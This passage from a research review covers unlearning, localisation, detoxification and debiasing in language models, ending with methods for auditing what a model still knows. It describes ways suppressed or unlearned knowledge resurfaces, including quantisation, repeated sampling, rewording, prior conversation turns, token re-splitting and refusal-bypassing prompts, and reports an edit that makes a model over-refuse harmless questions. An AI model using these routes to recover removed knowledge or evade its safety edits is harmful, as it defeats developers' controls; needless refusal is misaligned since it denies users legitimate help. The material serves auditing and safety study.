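The experiment is good evidence that a developer doesn't need to find the right weights to get a good balance between forgetting and retention, but it can't show that location is irrelevant to removal. When training changed only the random value vectors, the vectors that held the planted facts stayed unchanged. Restoring the random vectors' old values would therefore recover every planted fact. This is suppression by the definition used here, and the scores gave no way to tell it apart from what happened when training changed the right vectors.

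### Planting personal data in scattered weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in two models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, chosen individually from across the network rather than as whole neurons. They excluded the last two layers and a few other parts. They then continued pretraining on ordinary text mixed with text about the invented people. Training on ordinary text could change any weight, but training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models memorised too few details to be useful.

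Three groups formed the forget set and three formed the retain set. In each test, a model had to forget one type of detail, such as email addresses, for 100 people and keep another type for 100 others. The researchers compared AlphaEdit, SimNPO and MemFlex with OracleGrad, which applies plain gradient difference only to the weights that hold the forget set. MemFlex uses gradients to pick the parts of a model where the knowledge to forget differs most from the knowledge to keep.

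They also measured localisation precision. Each weight gets a score for signs of unlearning, such as how far it moved and whether it moved back towards its value before the planting. The precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A value of 1 means that the method hit only the right weights, and 0.5 means that it did no better than chance. The results for email addresses were:

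| Model and method | Forgotten addresses: tokens still correct | Retained details: tokens still correct | Change in MMLU, in points | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
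| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

OracleGrad has high precision only because it couldn't change any other weights. The other methods' low precision is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in a few layers, and a method that works on layers or neurons can hardly pick out individual weights scattered at random. Ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a random 5% of the weights, so a method could fail this test and still be useful on an ordinary model.

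In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. MemFlex seems to match OracleGrad on email addresses in the same model, but the probability that the model would give a complete answer it was meant to retain was close to zero after MemFlex, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad.

Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the models on the details of other invented people and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

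For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, OracleGrad had no advantage over SimNPO. The same people's driver's licence details leaked after both methods, perhaps because some details are harder to erase whichever weights a method changes. No phone numbers leaked from the 7B model after MemFlex, whose precision was at chance level. SimNPO also made the 7B model forget phone numbers more thoroughly in the first place, with 1.1% of tokens still correct, compared with 11.0% after OracleGrad.

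### Why the two planting studies disagree

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust, while Lee and colleagues question whether a developer has to change any particular set of weights. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their different conclusions.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the planted facts | 10% of value vectors | 15% of individual weights for the forget set |
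| How they planted the facts | Fine-tuning with all other weights frozen | Further pretraining, with ordinary text changing all the weights |
| What they compared the right location with | A random location of the same size, with the same loss | Other methods, with different losses and different limits on what they could change |
| Main measures | Forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention, precision and leakage after retraining |

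The difference in measures explains part of the disagreement. Blocking a fact in the wrong place can produce the same answers as deleting it in the right place, and only a later disturbance, such as retraining, might show which one happened. Targeting the right location may therefore make forgetting last longer without improving the immediate balance between forgetting and retention. The results for email addresses fit this explanation, but those for phone numbers and driver's licences don't, because there SimNPO withstood retraining as well as OracleGrad did. The retraining may have been too weak to expose what SimNPO left behind, since it used other people's details rather than a sample of the forgotten ones.

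The comparisons also differ in what they can prove. Lee and colleagues changed only the location, but OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its loss and the number of weights it may change. Restricting training to a random 15% of the weights might also protect a model's general abilities. Boglioni and colleagues did not run gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size, so their results can't separate the benefit of choosing the right weights from that of changing fewer weights.

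How the facts got into the model may also matter. In the TOFU experiment, the planted value vectors received the facts last, and the rest of the network never adapted to them. In the other study, training on ordinary text kept changing the whole network while the models memorised the personal details, so other weights could have come to depend on the planted ones. Neither study tests how much this matters.

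One experiment would settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could plant facts in known weights, run the same unlearning method on those weights and on a random set of the same size, and then retrain both models on some of the forgotten facts. But the result might not carry over to facts that a model learned in ordinary training. Those facts appear in many texts, and the model can often retrieve them in more than one way, so there may be no single set of weights that holds them.

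### Locations that shift during training

A correct map of where a fact is stored may still go out of date, because developers make the map before unlearning, which then changes the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging whether a film review is positive. At each step they mapped the task's circuit, meaning the parts of the model that matter most for the task and the connections between them. They measured how far a circuit had shifted by adding up the changes in every connection's effect on the output.

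The circuits shifted considerably, even for tasks the models could already do well. Attention parts shifted much more than MLP parts. The researchers then trained only 800 parts located in advance, or 800 random parts with the same mix of attention and MLP weights. On arithmetic, both methods worked better than training the whole model, but training the located parts was not substantially better than training the random ones. Parts located after unrestricted training worked better than those located beforehand, but a developer would have to train the model once to locate them.

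Facts depend more on MLP layers, so their locations should be more stable. Chen and colleagues tested this by making a model forget the biology part of WMDP. The model got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong when they trained the located parts, 71.6% when they trained random parts and 68.5% when they trained the whole model. Its accuracy on general questions was 45.7%, 44.1% and 46.7%, respectively. For comparison, they made a model unlearn induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, which depends mainly on attention. Training the located parts instead of random ones improved forgetting by only 0.3 points and retention by only 0.8 points.

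Chen and colleagues call the success of localisation on factual knowledge an "illusion of effectiveness", because it depends on MLP layers changing slowly. This is a fair warning to people who want to use the method on skills, but it is a weak objection to using it to remove facts, since a developer only needs the map to stay accurate. A bigger problem is that targeting the mapped parts caused only two points more forgetting than targeting random parts, which may not justify the work of making the map. The study also did not retrain the models to see whether the forgetting lasted.

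### Choosing weights by what training would do to them

The place that holds a fact may be a bad place to intervene. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a small set of added weights known as a LoRA. Their localisation method identified which set of weights held a fact almost perfectly, scoring 0.981 where 0.5 is chance. They then used NPO to remove 36 facts, trying both places for each one. Changing the added weights gave the better balance of forgetting and side effects for 35 of the 36 facts. The better place held the fact in only 17 cases.

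That figure is weaker evidence against localisation than it sounds. The researchers tested their localisation method on 18 pairs of facts, which suggests that half of the 36 facts were in each place. If so, the agreement had to be close to half, because changing the added weights worked better almost every time. The experiment shows that one type of weight was much easier to change usefully than the other, but not that location is unimportant among weights of the same type, which are what a developer normally has to choose between.

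Qian and colleagues suggest ranking neurons by what the planned training would do to them. For each neuron's value vector, they use gradients to estimate how a small training step would affect the forget set, the knowledge to keep and some unrelated text. The score is

(expected forgetting − expected damage) / (expected change to unrelated text + a small constant),

and training changes only the neurons with the highest scores. The ranking depends on the unlearning method as well as on the facts. For the same TOFU-based task, the neurons chosen for NPO and those chosen for SimNPO had an overlap of only about 14%, measured as the share of all chosen neurons that appeared in both sets.

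They compared this approach with ten other ways of choosing neurons, including a random choice. On the TOFU-based task, the random choice came third of the ten with both NPO and SimNPO, ahead of a ranking by where the facts were stored. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found on similar data. But on the 7B model that Boglioni and colleagues had built, the random choice came ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO, while a method based on causal effects came first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO. Localisation therefore seems to help more on some data than on others, and a method that works well with one loss may do badly with another.

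The new score did better than most of the alternatives. On the TOFU-based task, however, it beat the random choice by less than 0.01, while it beat the weakest method by 0.14 with NPO and 0.30 with SimNPO. With gradient difference on the planted personal data, five of the eight alternatives had higher average scores, mostly because of their results on birth cities.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether it helps to update the choice of neurons during unlearning. At step 160 of 200, they checked whether swapping some neurons for others would improve the result. On the planted data with NPO, this raised an average score of about 6.2 by only 0.002. With gradient difference, six of 12 runs improved and six stayed the same. The gains were small, perhaps because only 40 steps remained, but they also fit the finding that MLP layers shift slowly.

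All these rankings are based on the balance between forgetting and damage to the rest of the model, measured at the end of unlearning without any retraining. A set of neurons could therefore rank first because changing it hides the answer and does little damage, even if the fact remains in weights that unlearning didn't change.

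## Stereotypes and offensive language

A fact such as Michael Jordan's sport links one subject to one object, so a developer at least knows which link to look for. A stereotype is spread across many associations. A model that assigns a higher probability to mechanics being men has learned to do so from a huge number of sentences about mechanics, garages, engineers and wives. Part of that difference in probability may be accurate, since most mechanics are men.

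A slur is a single word, so a developer might well find the neurons that promote it. But if the developer removes the word from the model, the model can't detect abuse that contains it or explain to someone learning English why the word hurts people.

### Knowing a stereotype and relying on it

A model can contain information about a stereotype without applying the stereotype to people. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, asked models whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems than another. They found that models often identify such biases but still produce biased text. Most people would want to change only the biased text.

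Common tests don't separate the two very well. StereoSet gives a model sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with three possible endings: a stereotype ("soft"), its opposite ("determined") and nonsense ("fish"). The stereotype score, *ss*, is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, and 50 is considered ideal. The language score, *lms*, is the percentage on which it prefers a meaningful ending to nonsense. A combined score rewards both:

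ICAT = *lms* × min(*ss*, 100 − *ss*) / 50.

A model with an *lms* of 95.5 and an *ss* of 71.9 gets a combined score of 95.5 × (100 − 71.9) / 50 = 53.7. The *ss* alone can mislead, because a model too damaged to tell the endings apart would also score about 50.

BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups, comes closer to testing whether a model relies on stereotypes. Some questions don't give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that fills the gap with a stereotype gets them wrong. Others state the answer, but a model that has become too cautious will still answer "unknown".

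### What preference training does to toxic neurons

In 2024, Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how the preference-training method DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*). They trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or harmless, then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Under vocabulary projection, many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. For DPO, they created 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, with one ordinary and one toxic continuation in each pair.

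After DPO, GPT-2's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, but their neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny weight changes had moved the running vector away from the keys of the toxic neurons. DPO had only suppressed the toxicity, which returned when they made those keys easier to activate.

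This became a popular explanation of how preference training works, but Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that it accounts for only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. They applied DPO to four models, then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explained the reduction, this change alone should have reproduced most of it.

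| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest came mostly from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, with a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the new activations of only the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral but stayed slightly above it in Llama and Gemma. Leaving out the neurons that contributed more should have brought toxicity below DPO's level in every model, so attention may also contribute, or average activations may miss changes that depend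 on the prompt.

These results describe how DPO works and don't show the full effect the toxic neurons can have. DPO changes their activations only moderately, whereas in the earlier study, subtracting a single toxic value vector from GPT-2's final layer, with a large enough multiplier, lowered toxicity to 0.305. Both studies also find that DPO leaves the value vectors almost unchanged. But if toxicity is spread this widely, a developer could not get the same effect as DPO by deleting a small group of neurons.

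### Editing gender out of the upper layers

Before editing anything, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, separated stereotypes from facts about gender. They used professions that people had rated from −1 (female) to 1 (male) on two scales, one for what the word means and one for the stereotype. "Lifeguard" scores 0 for meaning and 0.6 for stereotype. The researchers then measured how strongly the LLaMA models preferred "he" to "she" after each profession and fitted the equation

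*P*("he") − *P*("she") = *a* × stereotype + *b* × meaning + *c*.

For LLaMA 7B, *a* was 0.235, *b* was 0.320 and *c* was 0.072. The equation predicts that the probability of "he" after "lifeguard" is higher than that of "she" by 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072 = 0.213, or about 21 percentage points.

Causal tracing pointed to the lowest MLP layers at the profession word and to layers 18–25 at the end of the prompt. The researchers edited the upper layers, which seemed to carry less information about what the words mean. Their method, DAMA, finds the directions in a layer's output that best link stereotyped prompts to gendered pronouns and removes them from the layer's value vectors. In LLaMA 7B, it removed 256 directions from each of nine layers.

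After the edit, *a* was −0.005 and *c* was −0.006, so the predicted preference after "lifeguard" was almost zero. But *b* also fell, to 0.038. For a word rated −1 for meaning and 0 for stereotype, the equation gives a 25-point preference for "she" before the edit and a 4-point preference after it. The equation fits individual words only roughly, but it suggests that the edited model might write "he" about a waitress almost as readily as "she". DAMA therefore removed much of the model's use of real information about gender along with the stereotype.

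The benefit also carried over poorly to other tests. WinoBias tests whether a model can tell which of two people in a sentence a pronoun refers to. LLaMA 7B's accuracy was 40.3 points higher when the answer fitted a stereotype than when it contradicted one, and DAMA reduced this gap only to 31.5 points. The StereoSet *ss* for gender fell from 71.9 to 69.3. The 7B model mostly kept its general abilities, but the 65B model lost 6 points on an easy science test.

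Fine-tuning the 7B model with a small set of added weights left *a* at 0.144 but kept *b* at 0.261, so it separated stereotype from meaning better than DAMA did. It also lowered the *ss* to 62.9. However, it nearly doubled perplexity, from 26.1 to 51.1, while DAMA raised it only to 28.9. Editing the layers identified by tracing therefore preserved the model's general ability better than fine-tuning did, but not its knowledge of what gendered words mean.

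### Teaching a network to make the edit

*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers race and religion as well as gender. It trains small editor networks to calculate changes to the value vectors in a few of a model's layers. A two-part loss trains the editors to make a stereotyped sentence and its opposite equally likely while keeping the probability of a nonsense sentence unchanged. Editing upper layers generally did less damage than editing the lowest ones.

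In Llama 3 8B, the *ss* fell from 72.3 to 49.2 for gender, from 65.0 to 53.5 for race and from 60.9 to 51.1 for religion. The *lms* dropped by 10 to 13 points, a large loss for a test that only requires the model to rate sensible text as more likely than nonsense. Accuracy on three general tests fell by 0.1 to 4.8 points.

The editors calculated each change from a batch of the test sentences, so a bias score near 50 mainly shows that an edit works on the sentences it was made from. Xu and colleagues also tested the edits with synonyms in place of the key words. Llama's *ss* for religion fell from 58.2 to 51.1, but Mistral's *ss* for gender moved away from 50, from 48.2 to 58.2. Many of the synonym scores were already close to 50 before editing, so there was little bias to remove.

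Pan and colleagues retested BiasEdit on newer models and got much worse results. After a gender edit, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 51.0% to 28.6%. After a race edit, it was 25.2%, about the same as guessing. On StereoSet items in which the model chooses a whole following sentence, the ICAT score for gender barely changed, from 70.0 to 70.2. A developer would have to test BiasEdit on their own model before relying on the original figures.

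### Intervening while the model runs

Several methods from 2026 change activations while the model runs and leave its weights alone. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first searched for the words that most skew a model's guesses about a person, such as "nurturing" for gender. They then used integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues did for knowledge neurons, to find which numbers in the final vector contribute most to the bias, and fixed those numbers at a constant value. Every layer has already run by then, so the method can only change how the model uses a stereotype, not whether its weights store it.

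One version starts from stereotyped words and predicts the group, and the other starts from the group and predicts the stereotyped words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first lowered the StereoSet stereotype score (*ss*) from 77.3 to 68.8 for gender, from 68.4 to 64.9 for nationality, from 77.0 to 67.9 for profession and from 56.9 to 51.4 for religion, with almost no loss in the language modeling score (*lms*). The second reduced the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers on a fill-in version of WinoBias from 25.3 points to 1.0.

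An older method that suppresses MLP neurons did much worse on these models. It did not change Llama 3.1's *ss* for gender. In Llama 3.2 3B it lowered the score from 82.4 to 44.7, but the *lms* also fell, from 97.7 to 66.4, which means the model chose unrelated endings like "fish" more often.

On BBQ, though, a written instruction to avoid bias worked about as well as changing the vector:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct when the answer is unknown | Correct when the text gives the answer |
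|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 54.5% | 91.2% |
| Written instruction | 75.1% | 86.1% |
| Final vector changed (second version) | 74.5% | 89.0% |

In Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions to 82.8% but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.6% to 69.0%. The best results with a changed vector were 68.8% on the unanswerable questions and 81.6% on the answerable ones. The main advantage of changing the vector is therefore that the model still uses clear evidence when it has some.

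KnowBias, a method by Pan and colleagues, strengthens neurons that help a model recognise bias, rather than weakening those linked to biased behaviour. It finds these neurons using as few as 45 yes-or-no questions and strengthens them while the model is running. In Llama 3.2 3B, the ICAT score on the sentence-choice items rose from 70.0 to 85.9 for gender, from 74.9 to 80.8 for race and from 62.0 to 72.0 for religion.

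The effect carried over well between groups. Neurons found only with questions about race raised the gender score to 85.5, slightly more than neurons found with questions about gender did. The effect carried over less well between models and tests. In Qwen3 4B, the same scores for race and religion fell by 2 to 3 points, and accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 77.8% to 74.0%.

One of the paper's examples shows the problem with treating an even split as fair. In an item about race, the original model gave a probability of 84% to a continuation about a man taking food to a homeless shelter and 11% to "He was looking for a car to steal." KnowBias changed both to 50%. This improved the model's score, but it also made the model over four times as likely to describe the man as a thief.

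*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) concludes from another neuron-suppression experiment that bias is localised rather than diffuse, and reports little loss of performance on software-engineering tasks. It leaves generative models to future work. As with facts, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the bias is stored, since Lin and colleagues reduced bias by changing a vector that stores nothing.

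### Editing a "toxic region"

Some research on detoxification is really about harmful requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, tested models on questions such as where to sell stolen art, combined with prompts designed to get around refusals. Their method, DINM, needs one such question with a safe and an unsafe reply:

1. It finds the layer where the running vectors for the two replies are furthest apart, and calls it the toxic layer.
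2. It fine-tunes only that layer's value vectors, so that the safe reply becomes more likely.
3. At the same time, it penalises changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question.

On new questions with new attack prompts, DINM raised the share of safe replies from 21.2% to 77.5% in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 48.7% to 93.6% in Mistral 7B. A simpler form of fine-tuning reached only 38.8% and 51.8%. The effect therefore extended to other requests and wordings, though part of it may come from a short instruction that DINM adds to every question. DINM also lowered Mistral's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 51.2% to 47.5% and its summarisation score from 16.4 to 13.0.

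Wang and colleagues argue that DINM reduces the toxicity of the weights themselves, while DPO only bypasses it. But DINM's loss depends only on the model's replies, so DINM may also suppress toxicity rather than remove it. Running vectors also tend to get longer as layers add to them, so the largest distance may occur at a late layer whether or not anything toxic is stored there.

To reduce toxic language, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, target attention heads, either steering them while the model is in use or fine-tuning them. They report that this reduces toxicity by up to 5.34% more than competing methods and keeps the text fluent.

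In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) looked for rows of weights that push a model towards complying with harmful requests but not with similar harmless ones, and set those rows to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the refusal rate for hate prompts from 49% to more than 80%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matching harmless prompts. Zeroing random rows in the same layers produced an average refusal rate of 27%, so the choice of rows mattered.

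But on a harder set of harmless questions that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 22 to 34 points. Eswar and colleagues also found that two ways of ranking the rows both worked, though they shared only 3–6% of their top choices. A model that refuses hateful requests can still contain a great deal of information about hate.

### Why some offensive text may help

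Removing offensive knowledge from a finished model is hard, but keeping it out of the training text can make the model harder to control later, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same amount of filtered web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice.

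Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text without intervention, but were better at recognising toxic text. They also responded more strongly to steering, which shifts the output of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model runs. The table shows the model's loss on ordinary text and its toxicity, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 minority groups.

| Intervention | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
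|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Weak steering left the model that had seen 4chan less toxic than strong steering left the other model, and did much less damage to its language. A likely reason is that a model with few examples of a concept represents it in directions it also uses for other things. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny transformer, where patterns that were rare in training overlapped more with other patterns. If the direction for toxicity represents little else, steering away from it disturbs less of what the model has learned.

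About 10% 4chan text worked best, and steered toxicity rose again beyond that. The best share for a much larger model could be quite different. The models trained with 4chan text also saw more text overall, which may account for some of the benefit. The approach also depends on the steering staying on. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off and use a model that is more toxic than one trained on filtered text.

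### A moderation tool and a general assistant

Suppose a forum uses a model to label abusive posts. If the forum receives 200 abusive posts a day and the model detects 90% of them, it misses 20. If removing the model's knowledge of slurs lowered its detection rate to 75%, it would miss 50. The forum would gain nothing from the removal, because the model only outputs labels. An edit that made the model refuse hateful prompts would be even worse if the model then refused to label the posts.

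The developer should therefore keep the offensive knowledge, and the Olmo results suggest including some abusive text in training. Stereotypes still matter because the tool might flag harmless posts more often when they mention Muslims or gay people. The developer can test this by changing only the group named in a post and comparing the labels. If the labels differ, strengthening the neurons that recognise bias is worth trying, since it doesn't delete anything, though Pan and colleagues did not test it on moderation.

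A general assistant writes text for people, so its developer has more reason to suppress slurs. Preference training is a reasonable start because it roughly halved toxicity in the models Yang and colleagues studied, and the assistant can still explain what a slur means. The refusal edit would be a poor choice because the edited Llama would refuse 570 to 880 of every 1,000 harder harmless questions, compared with 300 before the edit.

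To reduce stereotyping, the developer could start with a written instruction and test how it affects decisions, for example by giving the assistant the same job application under different names. The test should also include applications with clearly different qualifications, because an instruction made Llama 3.2 3B worse at using evidence. If the same happens to the assistant, changing the final vector may be a better compromise. An edit like DAMA would be harder to justify for an assistant that also has to translate and write about real people, because the edit could make it lose track of who is a woman and who is a man.

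Publishing the assistant's weights would let people undo the suppression of slurs, but that matters less than it would for instructions for a weapon, because people who want to use slurs already know them. The greater danger is that people could use the model to produce harassment in bulk. Deleting slurs from the model wouldn't prevent that, since it can write cruel messages in polite words.

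## Auditing what a model still knows

Suppose a developer announces that a model no longer holds the home addresses of 200 people. An auditor could check this in an hour by asking the model for the addresses, or over several months by having a second model trained without them. Other tests take somewhere between the two, and it makes sense to start with the quickest. If an address turns up, the removal has failed and the audit can stop. If none does, the auditor has ruled out only one way of getting the addresses back. How many more tests the auditor should run depends on whether the developer has to meet the output, recovery or retraining standard.

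The tests also need different kinds of access:

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Direct questions, rewordings and other formats | Permission to ask the model questions |
| Answer probabilities | A service that returns probabilities, or the weights |
| Probes of internal states | The weights |
| Inspection of the weights | The weights, preferably from before and after the removal |
| Compression | The weights |
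| Relearning test | The weights or a fine-tuning service, and some of the removed facts |
| Comparison with a retrained reference model | The training data and enough computing power to train a second model |

### Asking questions

An auditor who asks 300 direct questions and gets no address can be about 95% confident that the model would reveal one in response to fewer than 1% of similar questions. If the rate were 1%, the chance of getting no address in all 300 answers would be only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. This meets the output standard for questions of that kind, but the model may respond differently to other wordings.

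The way the model chooses its words matters too. Many tests take the most probable word at every step, while chatbots usually pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Leak@k* found that supposedly forgotten information reliably came back when researchers sampled several answers to the same question. If each answer has a probability *p* of revealing an address, the probability that at least one of *k* answers reveals it is

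1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 2% and *k* = 50, the probability that the answer appears at least once is 64%. Repeated sampling works best for facts that are hard to guess. A model that had never encountered Michael Jordan and guessed his sport at random from four options would name basketball at least once in five tries 76% of the time.

The next step is to reword the questions. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a model that had undergone gradient ascent reproduced an average of 19 tokens of a memorised passage when given the prompt used in unlearning, and 35 when the prompt covered a different stretch of the passage. Questions that need several steps are also worth including. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that these tend to use different routes through the network from direct questions, and that unlearning often leaves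 those routes intact. Earlier parts of the conversation can matter too. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), a single earlier exchange completely undid the effect of SimNPO on 40 questions. Even splitting an unchanged question into different tokens can change the result. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found that 38.6% of the alternative splits they tried brought back the answer from before an edit or unlearning.

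### Good benchmark scores and high leakage

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, combined many such rewordings to study supposedly forgotten information. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. One method, AltPO, penalises the old answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

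They first scored the models with the standard measure, TOFU's *forget quality*. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to right and wrong answers with those of a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors. The score is the p-value of a statistical test, so a score near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference, not that nearly 100% of the information is gone.

A second model then wrote eight kinds of questions about each of the 40 forgotten facts and revised the questions that failed. A third model scored every reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

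| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

By this measure, the model with the best forget quality leaked nearly as much as the model that had forgotten nothing. Multiple-choice questions produced the fewest leaks, between 45% and 70%, so an audit using only that format would have understated the leakage. Plain translations into seven languages leaked in 2.95% of cases, but the researchers scored those by word overlap, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

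The leak rates are probably too high. A person checked ten replies and found that three of the automatic verdicts were wrong. Two supposed leaks were false answers, one of which called a florist an architect, and one real leak was missed. Revising the failed questions gave the scoring model more chances to make such mistakes. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for a model that had never learned about the authors, so it is hard to say how much of the 70–80% is guesswork.

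Some of the leaks were certainly real, though. One reply reproduced a 23-word sentence about an author's themes word for word. Whatever the exact leak rate, one such reply is enough to show an auditor that the model still contains some of the information.

### Looking inside the model

If questioning the model reveals nothing, the auditor can rank complete answers by the probability the model gives them, as Shone and Dunlap did with models trained to forget hacking. A high rank for the right answer suggests that the model still holds the fact, unless that answer just sounds more plausible than the wrong ones. A low rank is weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because methods such as NPO train the model to lower these probabilities.

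If a probe can still read an athlete's sport from the vector at the athlete's name, the early layers are still looking it up, even if later layers block the answer. If the probe can't read it, the fact may be gone, or something may be preventing the lookup while the weights are unchanged. Probes work better for sports and nationalities than for phone numbers, which have too many possible values.

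The auditor can also compare the weights before and after the removal. If the value vectors that supplied a fact have hardly changed, as Hong and colleagues found for most unlearning methods, the model almost certainly still contains the fact. Even if they have changed a lot, other neurons may still store it. An auditor can be certain whether a method changed the right weights only if researchers planted the facts in known places, as in LACUNA.

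### Compressing the weights

People who download a model often quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Four bits allow only 16 values, so weights that are close together become identical. Suppose the available values are 0.02 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.113 to 0.116. Both numbers round to 0.12, so quantisation erases the change to that weight.

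In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, restores unlearned knowledge. With unlearning methods that try to protect other knowledge, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to four bits. Protecting other knowledge tends to keep the weight changes small, so rounding removes many of them.

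A model that fails this test still had most of the knowledge in its weights, masked by small corrections. An ordinary user could unintentionally restore that knowledge by compressing the model. Passing shows only that the model changed by more than the rounding step. For example, if unlearning made the neurons that suppress a fact 50 times more active, compression would preserve both those neurons and the fact.

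### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

Relearning tests retrain a model on some of the removed facts and then ask about the rest. If the facts are related, the retraining could also teach the model the ones it is asked about. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that avoids this problem.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a method has really removed the answer (1948), the weights it leaves behind should look the same, apart from random variation, as they would if the true answer had been 1949. In symbols,

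*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the answer, θ stands for the original weights, *U* is the unlearning procedure, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not reveal that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980.
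2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They retrain it on four fifths of the facts, which is 628 questions.
4. They ask it about the remaining 157.

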